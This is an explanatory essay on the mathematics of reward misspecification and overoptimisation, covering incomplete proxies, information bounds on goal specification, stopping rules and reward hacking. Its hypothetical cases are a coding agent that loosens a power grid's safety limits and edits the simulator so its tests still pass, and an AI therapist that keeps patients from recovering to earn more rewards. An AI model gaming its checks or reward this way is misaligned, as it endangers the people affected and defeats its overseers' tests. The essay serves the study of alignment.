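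In the exponential example, the sensitivity of *x* is *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. At (−2, 2) it is 7.4 for *x* and 0.14 for *y*, so moving resources from *y* to *x* helps a lot. At (0, 0) both sensitivities are 1 and there is nothing left to gain. At (5, −5) the robot is giving up *y*, worth 148 per unit, to get *x*, worth 0.007 per unit. In the failing example, both sensitivities are 1 everywhere.

Proposition 1 gives sufficient conditions for Theorem 2 to apply. The sensitivity of each attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Raising an attribute must always use at least some fixed minimum of resources per unit. *U* and *C* must both be *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of functions, one for each attribute.

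These conditions suffice because pushing the world far enough in one direction either exhausts the resources or lowers some attributes to raise others. In the second case, the growing attributes eventually matter less than the shrinking ones by at least a fixed margin. Each further unit of resource moved from the shrinking attributes to the growing ones then loses at least a fixed amount of utility, so the total loss grows without limit.

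Falling sensitivity is a reasonable assumption about many things. It covers diminishing returns, where a tenth holiday adds less than the first, and increasing difficulty, where the last few cases of a disease are the hardest to prevent. Hadfield-Menell told Imbue that many of the paper's assumptions are standard in economics, but that without diminishing returns, "perhaps you're okay" with a large reallocation.

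Separability is harder to accept, and a NeurIPS reviewer called it "an incredibly strong assumption". It means that the value of one attribute can't depend on the level of another, yet a week's holiday is worth much more to someone well enough to enjoy it. But Proposition 1 only gives sufficient conditions, so a world without separability may still satisfy Theorem 2.

### Why things may improve at first

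Theorem 2 is about the long run and doesn't imply that optimisation helps at first. If the exponential example starts at (0, 0), the first step already does harm. The first step on the platform also does harm if the designers name diversity and well-being instead of ad revenue and engagement. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the system then takes attention away from the two attributes that have the least, and utility falls from 16 to 14.1 without ever rising.

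Theorem 3 establishes the early gain under separate conditions. The proxy must include the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the starting state, and it must assign them the same value the human would if all other attributes stayed at their starting levels. Utility must be concave, the constraint must be convex, and both must be smooth. The robot must also be *efficient*, meaning that it never moves to a state if another possible state does at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. Under these conditions, there is a region around the start in which any state that the efficient robot can reach, and that scores higher on the proxy, is also better for the human.

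The efficiency condition rules out pointless damage. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a system could raise ad revenue by 0.01 and cut diversity by 3, leaving most of the freed attention unused. The proxy would rise, but utility would fall by almost 3. Theorem 2 allows such a system, so an early gain can't be guaranteed without some condition of this kind.

In the proof of Theorem 3, moving resources from an omitted attribute to a named one raises utility in proportion to the amount moved, because the named attribute has the higher sensitivity. The sensitivities change as the robot moves, which can reduce the gain, but this effect grows only with the square of the distance. A small enough move therefore always raises utility.

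On the platform, the sensitivities start at 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right pair. The gains continue until all four sensitivities are equal, at (5, 5, 5, 5). The theorem guarantees some region of improvement but not its size, so in a real case the good phase might be very short.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that nobody can identify the most sensitive attributes without already knowing *U* and *C*. A designer who knew *U* could just give it to the robot. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to use Theorem 3 to choose attributes, but it matters much less if the aim is to explain why optimisation so often starts well. People tend to set targets for whatever is going badly, which is likely to be what matters most at the time.

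Hadfield-Menell gave Imbue the example of executive pay. He said large share packages for chief executives spread from the 1980s because executives had focused too little on the share price, so tying their pay to it helped shareholders at first. He suggested that some of the stock market's side effects on the rest of the world may be examples of the later harm. He offered this as an analogy from outside his own field, and it shouldn't count as evidence for the theorem.

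He also described a simpler source of early gains. A world that nobody has optimised usually contains unused resources, which a robot can use without taking anything from anyone. Suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4 and most of its users' attention unused. An efficient system uses that attention first and reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is 16. It starts to cut diversity and well-being only after that, and utility falls to 14.1.

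While there are idle resources, an efficient robot has no need to lower any attribute, so it does good whichever attributes the proxy contains. Hadfield-Menell remarked that for the first bit of optimisation it probably doesn't matter much whether the objective is perfect. Early success is therefore weak evidence of a good objective, just as it was for the walker. In this version of the example, the platform ends far above its starting level of 4, so users are still much better off than if nobody had switched the system on, even though it overoptimises.

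### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 2 applies only if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the exponential example, suppose *y* can't go below −1. The robot then stops at (1, −1), where utility is about −3.1, which is worse than the peak of −2 but well above the −7.5 at the start. With a floor at −2, utility ends where it started, and with a floor at −5, it ends far below that.

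Real floors come from many places. A law may set one, and a platform that makes its users miserable enough will lose them. How low the floors are in a particular case is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle. The theorem doesn't require an AI with very general abilities, although a NeurIPS reviewer rejected the whole set-up on the grounds that it did and that no system had such abilities in 2020. A system with one narrow task satisfies the condition if it can drive down something important that its designers left out of its goal, and even a very versatile system doesn't satisfy it if the floors are high.

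In the model, every attribute also competes with every other. A reviewer remarked that the assumptions of strict increase are "doing a lot of work", and this one rules out many ordinary cases. For example, a head teacher who cares only about exam marks still won't deprive pupils of sleep, because tired children do worse in exams. Optimising marks therefore protects sleep up to a point, even though sleep isn't part of the proxy.

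This protection lasts only while the optimiser depends on the thing people value. Farmers fed and stabled millions of draught horses while they needed them for ploughing, but kept far fewer once they had tractors. An optimiser that finds a way to do without something people value is closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, and more capable optimisers will presumably find more such ways. This is a reason to take the competition assumption more seriously for very capable systems than for a school timetable, though the model doesn't describe how dependence ends.

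The assumption of complete optimisation is decisive in some worlds but makes little difference in others. In the table, users fall below their starting level of 16 only after the proxy passes 14, and its maximum is 14.14. An optimiser that covered 98 per cent of the distance from 2 to the maximum would leave them at about 16.5, worse than the peak but better than the start. Many real optimisers would run out of time, money or ideas before going further. In the exponential example, the proxy has no maximum and the damage sets in early, so the harm does not depend on complete optimisation.

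The theorem also doesn't cover a proxy that stops rising once the robot reaches a target. If the human asks for *x* to be at least 1 and places no value on more, the robot can stop at (1, −1). Bostrom's worry about a machine that keeps checking whether it has really made a million paperclips would need a separate argument, because this model includes no uncertainty about the state of the world.

In the basic model, the human also sets the proxy once and never intervenes. If she can switch the robot off or change its proxy along the way, harm is no longer guaranteed, and one of the paper's proposed remedies relies on this.

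Finally, the model has no time scale. The variable *t* only puts the states in order, so a robot that moved a million times more slowly would satisfy the same theorem. The fall might come next week or centuries from now, and nobody can use the result to work out whether a particular system is still in its good phase or how long that phase will last.

### The theorem and its summaries

The short summary on Imbue's page, in which early "positive utility" gives way to "negative utility", combines two theorems and omits their conditions. The initial rise depends on an efficient robot and a well-chosen proxy, or on idle resources. The later fall depends on low floors, complete optimisation and a human who never steps in. "Negative" must also mean lower than at the start, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

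Hadfield-Menell was more careful in the interview. He said that optimising a fixed proxy either drives certain features to a minimum or, if it hits no "environmental bounds", makes utility fall without limit. Only the second outcome is necessarily a disaster.

In his 2022 essay, Russell makes a much stronger claim than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports. He writes that all it takes "to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. But a very competent machine with an incomplete objective does limited damage if every attribute has a high minimum, and it may do none if people don't mind which attribute they get. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to the theorem. It concludes that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always give people less of what they wanted,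 since the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

Tegmark brought up his colleague's proof after comparing optimisation to travel on a slightly wrong heading. But the proof, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is about goals that leave something out altogether, not goals that are slightly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth, in a review earlier that year, found the theorem insightful but too narrow, because a proxy can also take account of every attribute and still be simpler than what people really value.

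In the exponential example, leaving *y* out of the proxy leads to unlimited loss, but including it with too little weight leads to a limited one. If the human gives *y* half its proper weight, the robot maximises −*e*<sup>−*x*</sup> − ½*e*<sup>−*y*</sup> and stops at about (0.35, −0.35), where utility is −2.12, close to the best possible value of −2. If *y* gets only a hundredth of its proper weight, the robot stops at about (2.3, −2.3), where utility is −10.1. That is worse than the −7.5 at which the human started, but utility falls no further.

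## How exact a stated goal would have to be

A goal can be wrong and still be good enough, as it was when *y* got half its proper weight. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about her wishes a designer would have to give an extremely capable system for its goal to be good enough. They measure this information in bits, the units used for the size of a computer file, and conclude that under certain conditions she would have to supply far more than anyone could.

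Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An *outcome* is a full record of what happens over time, and a *policy* is a complete plan of action. The environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The designer's true objective, *r*\*, gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1, but the agent receives only a proxy objective, *r̂*. The agent learns exactly how the environment works and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only proxies that leave something out, but the proxy here may be wrong in any way.

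### Two baselines and a threshold

The first baseline is the best *uninformed policy*, one chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which achieves nothing and does no great harm. Marklund and his co-authors call the average true score of the best such policy the "contemporary value", *V*<sub>0</sub>, because it represents the world before anyone deploys an AI.

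The second baseline is the best *uninformed reward function*. The agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises a score unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest. The average true score under such functions is the "primordial value", *V̄*, and its standard deviation is *σ̄*. The authors expect both to be close to zero and *V*<sub>0</sub> to be well above them, so a score of zero on this scale would be much worse than the present.

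The *safety threshold*, *V*<sup>†</sup>, can be anywhere from *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 up to *V*<sub>0</sub>, and any average score below it counts as catastrophic. "Catastrophic" is therefore broader here than in everyday use. If the threshold equals *V*<sub>0</sub>, an agent that does slightly worse than a robot lying on the floor counts as catastrophic. The score is also an average over many possible environments and true objectives, so an agent that scored 1 in four cases out of ten and 0 in the others would average 0.4 and fall below a threshold of 0.5.

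The paper's running example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power company's grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that did nothing would preserve that value, and one that acted at random would struggle to write a change the engineers accepted.

Suppose the company scores a very capable agent on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, so outages fall, and it edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and his co-authors accept that anyone who foresaw this could forbid it, but like Russell, they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

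### The lower bound

*Mutual information*, written *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*), measures how much the proxy reveals about the true objective. If a passenger's destination is equally likely to be any of 1,024 towns, naming it gives the driver 10 bits of information, and a hint that rules out half the towns gives 1 bit. If an agent builds its proxy from a fixed-length message, the message must be at least *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) bits long.

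The *attainability* of an outcome, *p*<sub>att</sub>, is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If the outcome is a detailed record of years of events, its attainability will be tiny, because every detail has to match.

Theorem 1 says that if the agent's average true score reaches the threshold, then

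$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\times d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\big)$$

Bern(*p*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and *d*<sub>KL</sub> is the KL divergence between two such coins, measured in bits (logarithms to base 2). If the proxy contains less information than this, the agent's average true score must be below the threshold.

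The theorem also requires that the true scores of different outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true objective be independent of what the environment makes attainable.

A simple special case in the paper explains both factors. Every outcome is either safe, with a score of 1, or unsafe, with a score of 0. Suppose one in a hundred is safe. Someone deals the outcomes at random into a million piles and picks one pile at random, and only the outcomes in that pile are attainable. The agent learns which pile was picked and chooses the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The designer has to choose the proxy without knowing the pile, so she needs it to rank a safe outcome highest in a good share of the million piles.

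If the proxy contains no information, the top outcome in a pile is safe one time in a hundred. Making sure it is safe would take about 6.6 bits, enough to single out one item in a hundred. Making it safe half the time would take about 2.3 bits, which is half of 6.6 minus about one bit, because it doesn't matter which piles go wrong.

The scores are independent, so information about one pile doesn't help with another. The bits therefore add up, and a million piles need about 2.3 million bits. In the theorem, the KL factor is the number of bits needed per pile, and the attainability factor is the number of piles.

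### Less than a megabyte, or a million terabytes

The general formula gives the same answer for a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term (*V̄* + *σ̄*/2) of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The answer is about 0.29 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a thousand | 290 bytes |
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
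| 0.0001 | one in a million | 0.71 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 290 megabytes |

Human judgement supplies bits slowly, though, because a rater's choice between two outcomes gives at most one bit. Getting 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million choices. A large company could pay for that, so these numbers don't make a safe goal impossible to state.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger figures for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, because each outcome is a record of all the future requests, data and test logs. Any one outcome is also so unlikely to be attainable that the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of them. The total would then be at least a million terabytes, more than a trillion times the figure of 0.29 megabytes.

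These figures are illustrations, not measurements. An attainability of one in a billion is easy to believe for a detailed record of events. A very large KL factor is harder to believe, because the factor grows very slowly as the baseline term shrinks. Making the baseline term a hundred times smaller raises the factor only from 2.3 bits to 5.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the factor would reach one terabyte only if the baseline term were about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

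How exact a goal must be depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and a long description doesn't make them rare. Most entries in a grid's logs could be different without anyone minding. If trillions of entries each had to be right, safe outcomes would be rare enough for the paper's argument, but the paper doesn't argue that they must be. It treats the information needed to identify *some* safe outcome as if it were the much larger amount needed to write one out in full.

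### Learning from similar cases

Independence is the least realistic of the theorem's conditions. It means that knowing how bad a blackout would be on Monday gives no information about how bad one would be on Tuesday, whereas people and neural networks both generalise from one case to similar ones. Theorem 2 partly allows for this by sorting outcomes into known categories, with the same true score for everything in a category and independent scores for different categories. The same formula then applies, but with the attainability of a whole category, which may be much higher than that of any one outcome.

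The authors doubt that this helps much. If the environment has no randomness and all the outcomes in a category are attainable in exactly the same environments, the category is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound does not fall.

The bound is much lower under the opposite assumption. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the rest. At least one of them is attainable in 63 per cent of environments, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Real categories presumably fall between these extremes, but nobody has measured where.

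The formula also uses the *most* attainable category. An agent can bring about "the grid keeps running as it does today" in nearly every environment by doing nothing, and one such category is enough to reduce the bound to a few bits. Theorem 2 assumes that this category is no more likely to be good than any other until the designer supplies some information, although people already know that it is acceptable. With a lower bound this small, the theorem no longer shows that a safe and useful goal is hard to state, although it may still be.

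### What the training data already contain

Language models learn a great deal about what people want before anyone gives them a goal. Developers train a large model on tens of terabytes of text, some of which is about human preferences. In principle, this text counts towards the required information, because the message in the theorem can be any kind of data set. It could easily supply enough if the true requirement is near 0.29 megabytes, but it would fall far short if the requirement is near a million terabytes.

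In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett's essay about GPT-4, one reader suggested that a designer could now point to human values with "a very small number of bits", by writing a line of code that asks the model what is good. Another replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short. Asking the model has the same weakness as the veto on monstrous plans, because a perfect maximiser would seek out the model's mistakes. Training data therefore weaken the claim that a designer can't supply enough information, but the remaining errors could still do harm.

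Shared knowledge also makes a large difference in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), which treats alignment as a conversation. A person and a machine, both perfectly rational and trying to agree, exchange messages until they expect nearly the same score on a task. The number of messages Nayebi can guarantee will be enough grows in proportion to the number of states the task can be in. A task that depends on 300 yes-or-no facts has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

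However, Aaronson had shown earlier that if the two begin with the same prior beliefs, the number of messages needn't depend on the number of states. Training on human text may bring a machine's prior beliefs closer to people's, but Nayebi warns that nobody can expect them to match every person's on every task.

### A perfect maximiser with a goal fixed in advance

The agent in Theorem 1 knows its environment completely and always finds the best policy for its proxy. A weaker agent would miss many of the harmful plans, and the theorem doesn't show how fast the danger grows as agents improve. Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers often stop training early and freeze the system's parameters before people use it. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything while in use, and the paper leaves open whether it might behave as if it were.

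The theorem applies only to consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes. A designer could instead score actions directly, for example by rewarding a system for doing what a person would have done. A rule against editing the simulator applies whichever outcomes turn out to be attainable, so the designer doesn't have to plan for each one. But a system that only imitates people is limited to what people already know how to do, whereas a designer who scores outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

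The paper's abstract extends the results to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. That seems too strong, because developers also train models to imitate human text, and imitation is not a consequentialist objective by the paper's definition.

The designer must also finish the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and most of the information she has to supply is needed for this reason. If the agent in the special case could tell her which pile was attainable and ask about that one, she would need to supply 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. The walker in the first section benefited in the same way from taking new bearings as she went.

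### How small an error can do harm

Information is only one way to measure how exact a goal is. Cross and colleagues imagine a test that limits how often the agent's scores differ from people's, and they don't assume that scores are independent. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People give 0.9 to the setting that sends both trains straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to those that turn one train, and 0 to the one that makes them crash. A proxy that matches the first three scores but gives the crash 1 is wrong about only one setting, but a strong optimiser will choose that setting. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single wrong score could still lead the optimiser to choose a harmful one.

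They prove that in a world that varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough if it allows any error at all. Someone can always add a very thin spike to the true objective at the worst possible state. The test will almost never sample the spike, but an optimiser will eventually find it. They admit that such a proxy isn't particularly natural. Their proof shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but estimating how often training would produce one would require further assumptions about which goals training tends to favour.

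People make a much more natural mistake when they reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains the danger with an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy. An agent moves between three states:

- The common state is worth 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability *ε*, and success takes the agent to the middle state.
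- The middle state costs 1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal is worth a large reward, *M*, and afterwards the agent returns to the common state.

Let *M* be 100 and *ε* be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the designer encourages progress by giving the middle state a proxy reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Moving on earns a proxy average of 1.03, but staying in the middle earns 5, so the agent stays there for ever and earns a true average of −1, the worst possible. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the middle state would have the same effect.

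The error is harmless if the goal is easier to reach again. With *ε* at 0.1, moving on earns a proxy average of 8.75, so the agent continues to the goal. A reward of *M*/20 for the middle state misleads it only when *ε* is below 1/19. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, the agent ends up with the worst result if *M* is large enough and *ε* is small enough. They don't show that slight confusion is this harmful in every environment. The risk is in environments where an agent can seldom reach the end but can stay at the means indefinitely.

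Designers reward intermediate steps with good reason, because systems then learn faster. But the same error can arise without anyone choosing to reward those steps. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy, and common methods of learning rewards from choices don't distinguish this motive from liking vegetables. In one experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

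The 2025 paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned to value each short success might keep asking for only one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more successes.

### Goldilocks' Law

A designer who can't make the goal more exact can make the agent optimise less. Theorem 3 of the 2026 paper, which its authors call "Goldilocks' Law", is about an agent under limited optimisation pressure. It begins with *P*<sub>0</sub>, an even mixture of all the best uninformed policies, and then chooses the mixture *P* that maximises

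$$\lambda\times(\text{expected proxy score})-d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

*λ* is the optimisation pressure. When *λ* is zero, the agent keeps its starting mixture of policies, and as *λ* rises, it moves further from that mixture to get a higher proxy score. A policy with expected proxy score *f* gets a weight proportional to its starting weight times *e*<sup>*λf*</sup>.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 equally likely ways to run the grid. Of these, 600 are ordinary, with a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 0.5. Another 399 are real improvements, with a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 0.8. The last one is the plan that loosens the safety limits, with a proxy score of 2 and a true score of −1.

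| Pressure *λ* | Chance of the harmful plan | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.58 |
| 6 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 98% | −0.97 |

As pressure increases, probability moves first from the ordinary plans to the many good ones, and then to the single plan with the highest proxy score, which is the harmful one. The average outcome is best at a pressure of about 2, but by then the harmful plan is 15 times as likely as it was at the start, so someone who cared mainly about avoiding a blackout would stop earlier.

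According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some level of pressure above zero, gives an average true score higher than *V*<sub>0</sub>. The only extra condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true objective plus random noise. The noise affects good and bad policies equally on average, so the first slight increase in optimisation pressure shifts weight towards the better ones.

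Theorem 3 establishes only the early gain, and the later harm comes from Theorem 1. If all uninformed policies are equally good, raising the pressure without limit produces the perfect maximiser of Theorem 1, whose average true score falls below the threshold when its proxy contains too little information. This harm is shown only on average across possible worlds, and it depends on all the conditions of Theorem 1.

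Theorem 3 gives limited practical guidance, because it shows only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It doesn't establish how large the gain is or how a designer could tell when to stop. It also doesn't cover proxies with a systematic bias, such as one that ignores users' well-being, and optimising such a proxy may do harm from the first step. And a designer couldn't build the proxy used in the proof, because she would have to start with the true objective and add noise to it.

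## Proofs from geometry and from measurement error

A designer can work out when to stop optimising if she knows how far her proxy objective might be from the true one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure that distance as an angle. Their stopping rule comes from a geometrical explanation of why the true objective rises and then falls, most of which can be shown in a two-dimensional drawing.

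### Objectives as directions

Karwowski and colleagues study agents in worlds with a finite number of situations and actions. For each policy, they list how often the agent takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. If we treat each list as coordinates, every policy becomes a point, and together the points fill a solid shape with flat sides. The shape has limits because an agent that does one thing more often must do something else less often.

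An objective assigns a reward to each action in each situation. A policy's expected total is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by how often the agent earns it. Treating these frequencies as coordinates makes each policy a point and the objective a direction. Moving the point in that direction raises the total at a constant rate, and moving it at right angles leaves the total unchanged. Two objectives with the same direction rank all policies identically.

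In two dimensions, the shape is like the floor of a room. Suppose the proxy rises towards the north and the true objective rises towards the north-east. An optimiser starts in the middle of the room and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it goes due north. Each metre adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 (the cosine of 45 degrees) to the true objective. After 5 metres it reaches the north wall, and the true objective has gained 3.5.

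The wall's western end is further north than its eastern end, so a line straight out through the wall points 20 degrees east of north. The optimiser can still raise the proxy by sliding west along the wall, gaining 0.34 per metre. But the true objective also increases to the east, so it now falls by 0.42 per metre.

If the true objective had pointed only 10 degrees east of north, it would have kept rising by 0.17 per metre along the wall. In general, the true objective can start to fall at a wall only if the angle between the two objectives is larger than the angle between the proxy and the outward perpendicular to that wall. A better proxy therefore makes a fall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

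In a shape with many walls, the optimiser meets one after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if it always takes the steepest route, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. Later walls are closer to perpendicular to the direction in which the proxy increases, so a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true goal fall. More optimisation therefore makes a fall more likely.

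In this picture, optimisation helps at first as long as the angle is under 90 degrees and the optimiser starts away from the walls. The later loss comes entirely from the walls, because the optimiser has nothing to overshoot, unlike the walker, who passes her village on open ground. Whether people end up worse off than they started depends on how long the wall is. In the room, sliding 8.4 metres along the wall would cancel the whole gain, but a corner might stop the optimiser well before that.

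### How often the true objective fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, a grid beside a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random rules. In each world they drew two objectives at random, treated one as the true objective, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. The score on the true objective rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 runs.

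That figure comes from proxies made by mixing the true goal with random numbers. Real designers don't make proxies that way, so we can't infer that one in five real proxies would cause a fall. The figure also counts any drop from the peak, however small, so it is evidence of overoptimisation but not of people ending up worse off than before. In follow-up tests on random worlds, the drop averaged less than 3 per cent of the gap between the worst and best policies, counting runs without a drop as zero.

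The drops were larger when the angle was larger, as the geometry predicts, and when the agent gave more weight to the distant future. The number of situations in the world made no clear difference. This gives some reason to expect the effect in larger problems too, although the largest worlds in the main experiment had only 512 situations.

### A rule for stopping

Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most *θ*. Karwowski and colleagues prove that moving from policy *A* to policy *B* would lower at least one true objective within that angle exactly when

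$$\frac{J(B)-J(A)}{\text{distance from }A\text{ to }B}\;<\;\sin\theta\times\lVert R\rVert$$

*J* is the expected proxy total, and ‖*R*‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise, which is 1 per metre in the room. The designer should therefore stop as soon as the proxy's gain per metre would drop below sin *θ*.

In the room, an angle of 45 degrees gives a threshold of 0.71. The optimiser gains 1 per metre heading north, so it continues until it reaches the wall. It would gain only 0.34 per metre along the wall, so it stops at that point, which is exactly where the true objective peaks. An angle of 10 degrees gives a threshold of 0.17, so the optimiser can safely move along the wall.

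The rule guarantees that the true objective never falls, as long as the real angle is no larger than *θ*. It prevented every fall in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world.

The rule loses so much because it stops when *any* true objective within the angle would start to fall. If the true objective had pointed north-west instead of north-east, sliding along the wall would have raised it by 0.91 per metre, and stopping would have forfeited all of that gain. The designer can't tell the two cases apart by watching the proxy.

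She also has to know *θ*, and the guarantee fails if she underestimates it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with a slower, more expensive check on the true objective, such as expert judgement. They also prove that a designer who can get a more accurate proxy whenever the rule requires her to stop will eventually reach the best policy for the true objective.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

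A designer would not need a stopping rule if improving her proxy could never lower the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such proxies exist. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards the robot only for the attic, this proxy for what she wants is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to her. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to her.

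That holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score. The designer couldn't write down an objective with exactly the right ranking to begin with, and a constant proxy can't guide optimisation because it doesn't distinguish between policies.

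In the room, if the proxy points north and the true objective points 10 degrees east of north, any step between 80 and 90 degrees west of north raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. A smaller angle between the two objectives narrows this harmful range, but the range disappears only when the angle is zero. A finite list of policies leaves gaps between the points, so there may be no two policies that differ by a step in the harmful range. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite list with at least two genuinely different policies allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor an exact copy of the true objective.

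This result is much weaker than it may sound, because a proxy can be hackable without an optimiser ever taking a harmful step. Nearly every proxy in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues must have been hackable, yet fewer than one run in five showed a fall in true reward. The definition also covers cases where the true reward rises as the proxy falls. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but as Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

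Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true objective under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a worse result on the true objective than the base policy does. This corresponds to the third claim, that people end up worse off than they started. Designers can also hope to avoid reward hacking in this sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a proxy repaired with feedback can't do worse than the base policy.

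### Measurement error

A proxy can also fail because it measures the right thing inexactly. For example, a publisher might choose manuscripts by one reader's rating, which is the book's quality plus an error that depends on the reader's taste and mood. The publisher optimises by choosing from the highest-rated manuscripts, and can apply more optimisation pressure when there are more manuscripts to choose from.

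Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The expected quality of a book with rating *m* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{rating}=m]=\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}\times m$$

If the variances are equal, expected quality is half the rating. A book rated 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 is luck. The publisher will be disappointed if she takes ratings at face value, but a book rated 6 is still better on average than one rated 4. Expected quality keeps rising with the rating, however high the rating goes, so errors of this kind never cause overoptimisation.

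Normal errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so extreme values are less rare. Wealth and share returns are examples. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones that have the same average and variance, but whose probability density falls off in proportion to 1/*x*<sup>4</sup>.

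| Rating | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, expected quality peaks at a rating of about 3 and then falls back towards zero, the average for all manuscripts. A publisher who bought the highest-rated manuscript in a very large pile would do hardly better than one who picked at random.

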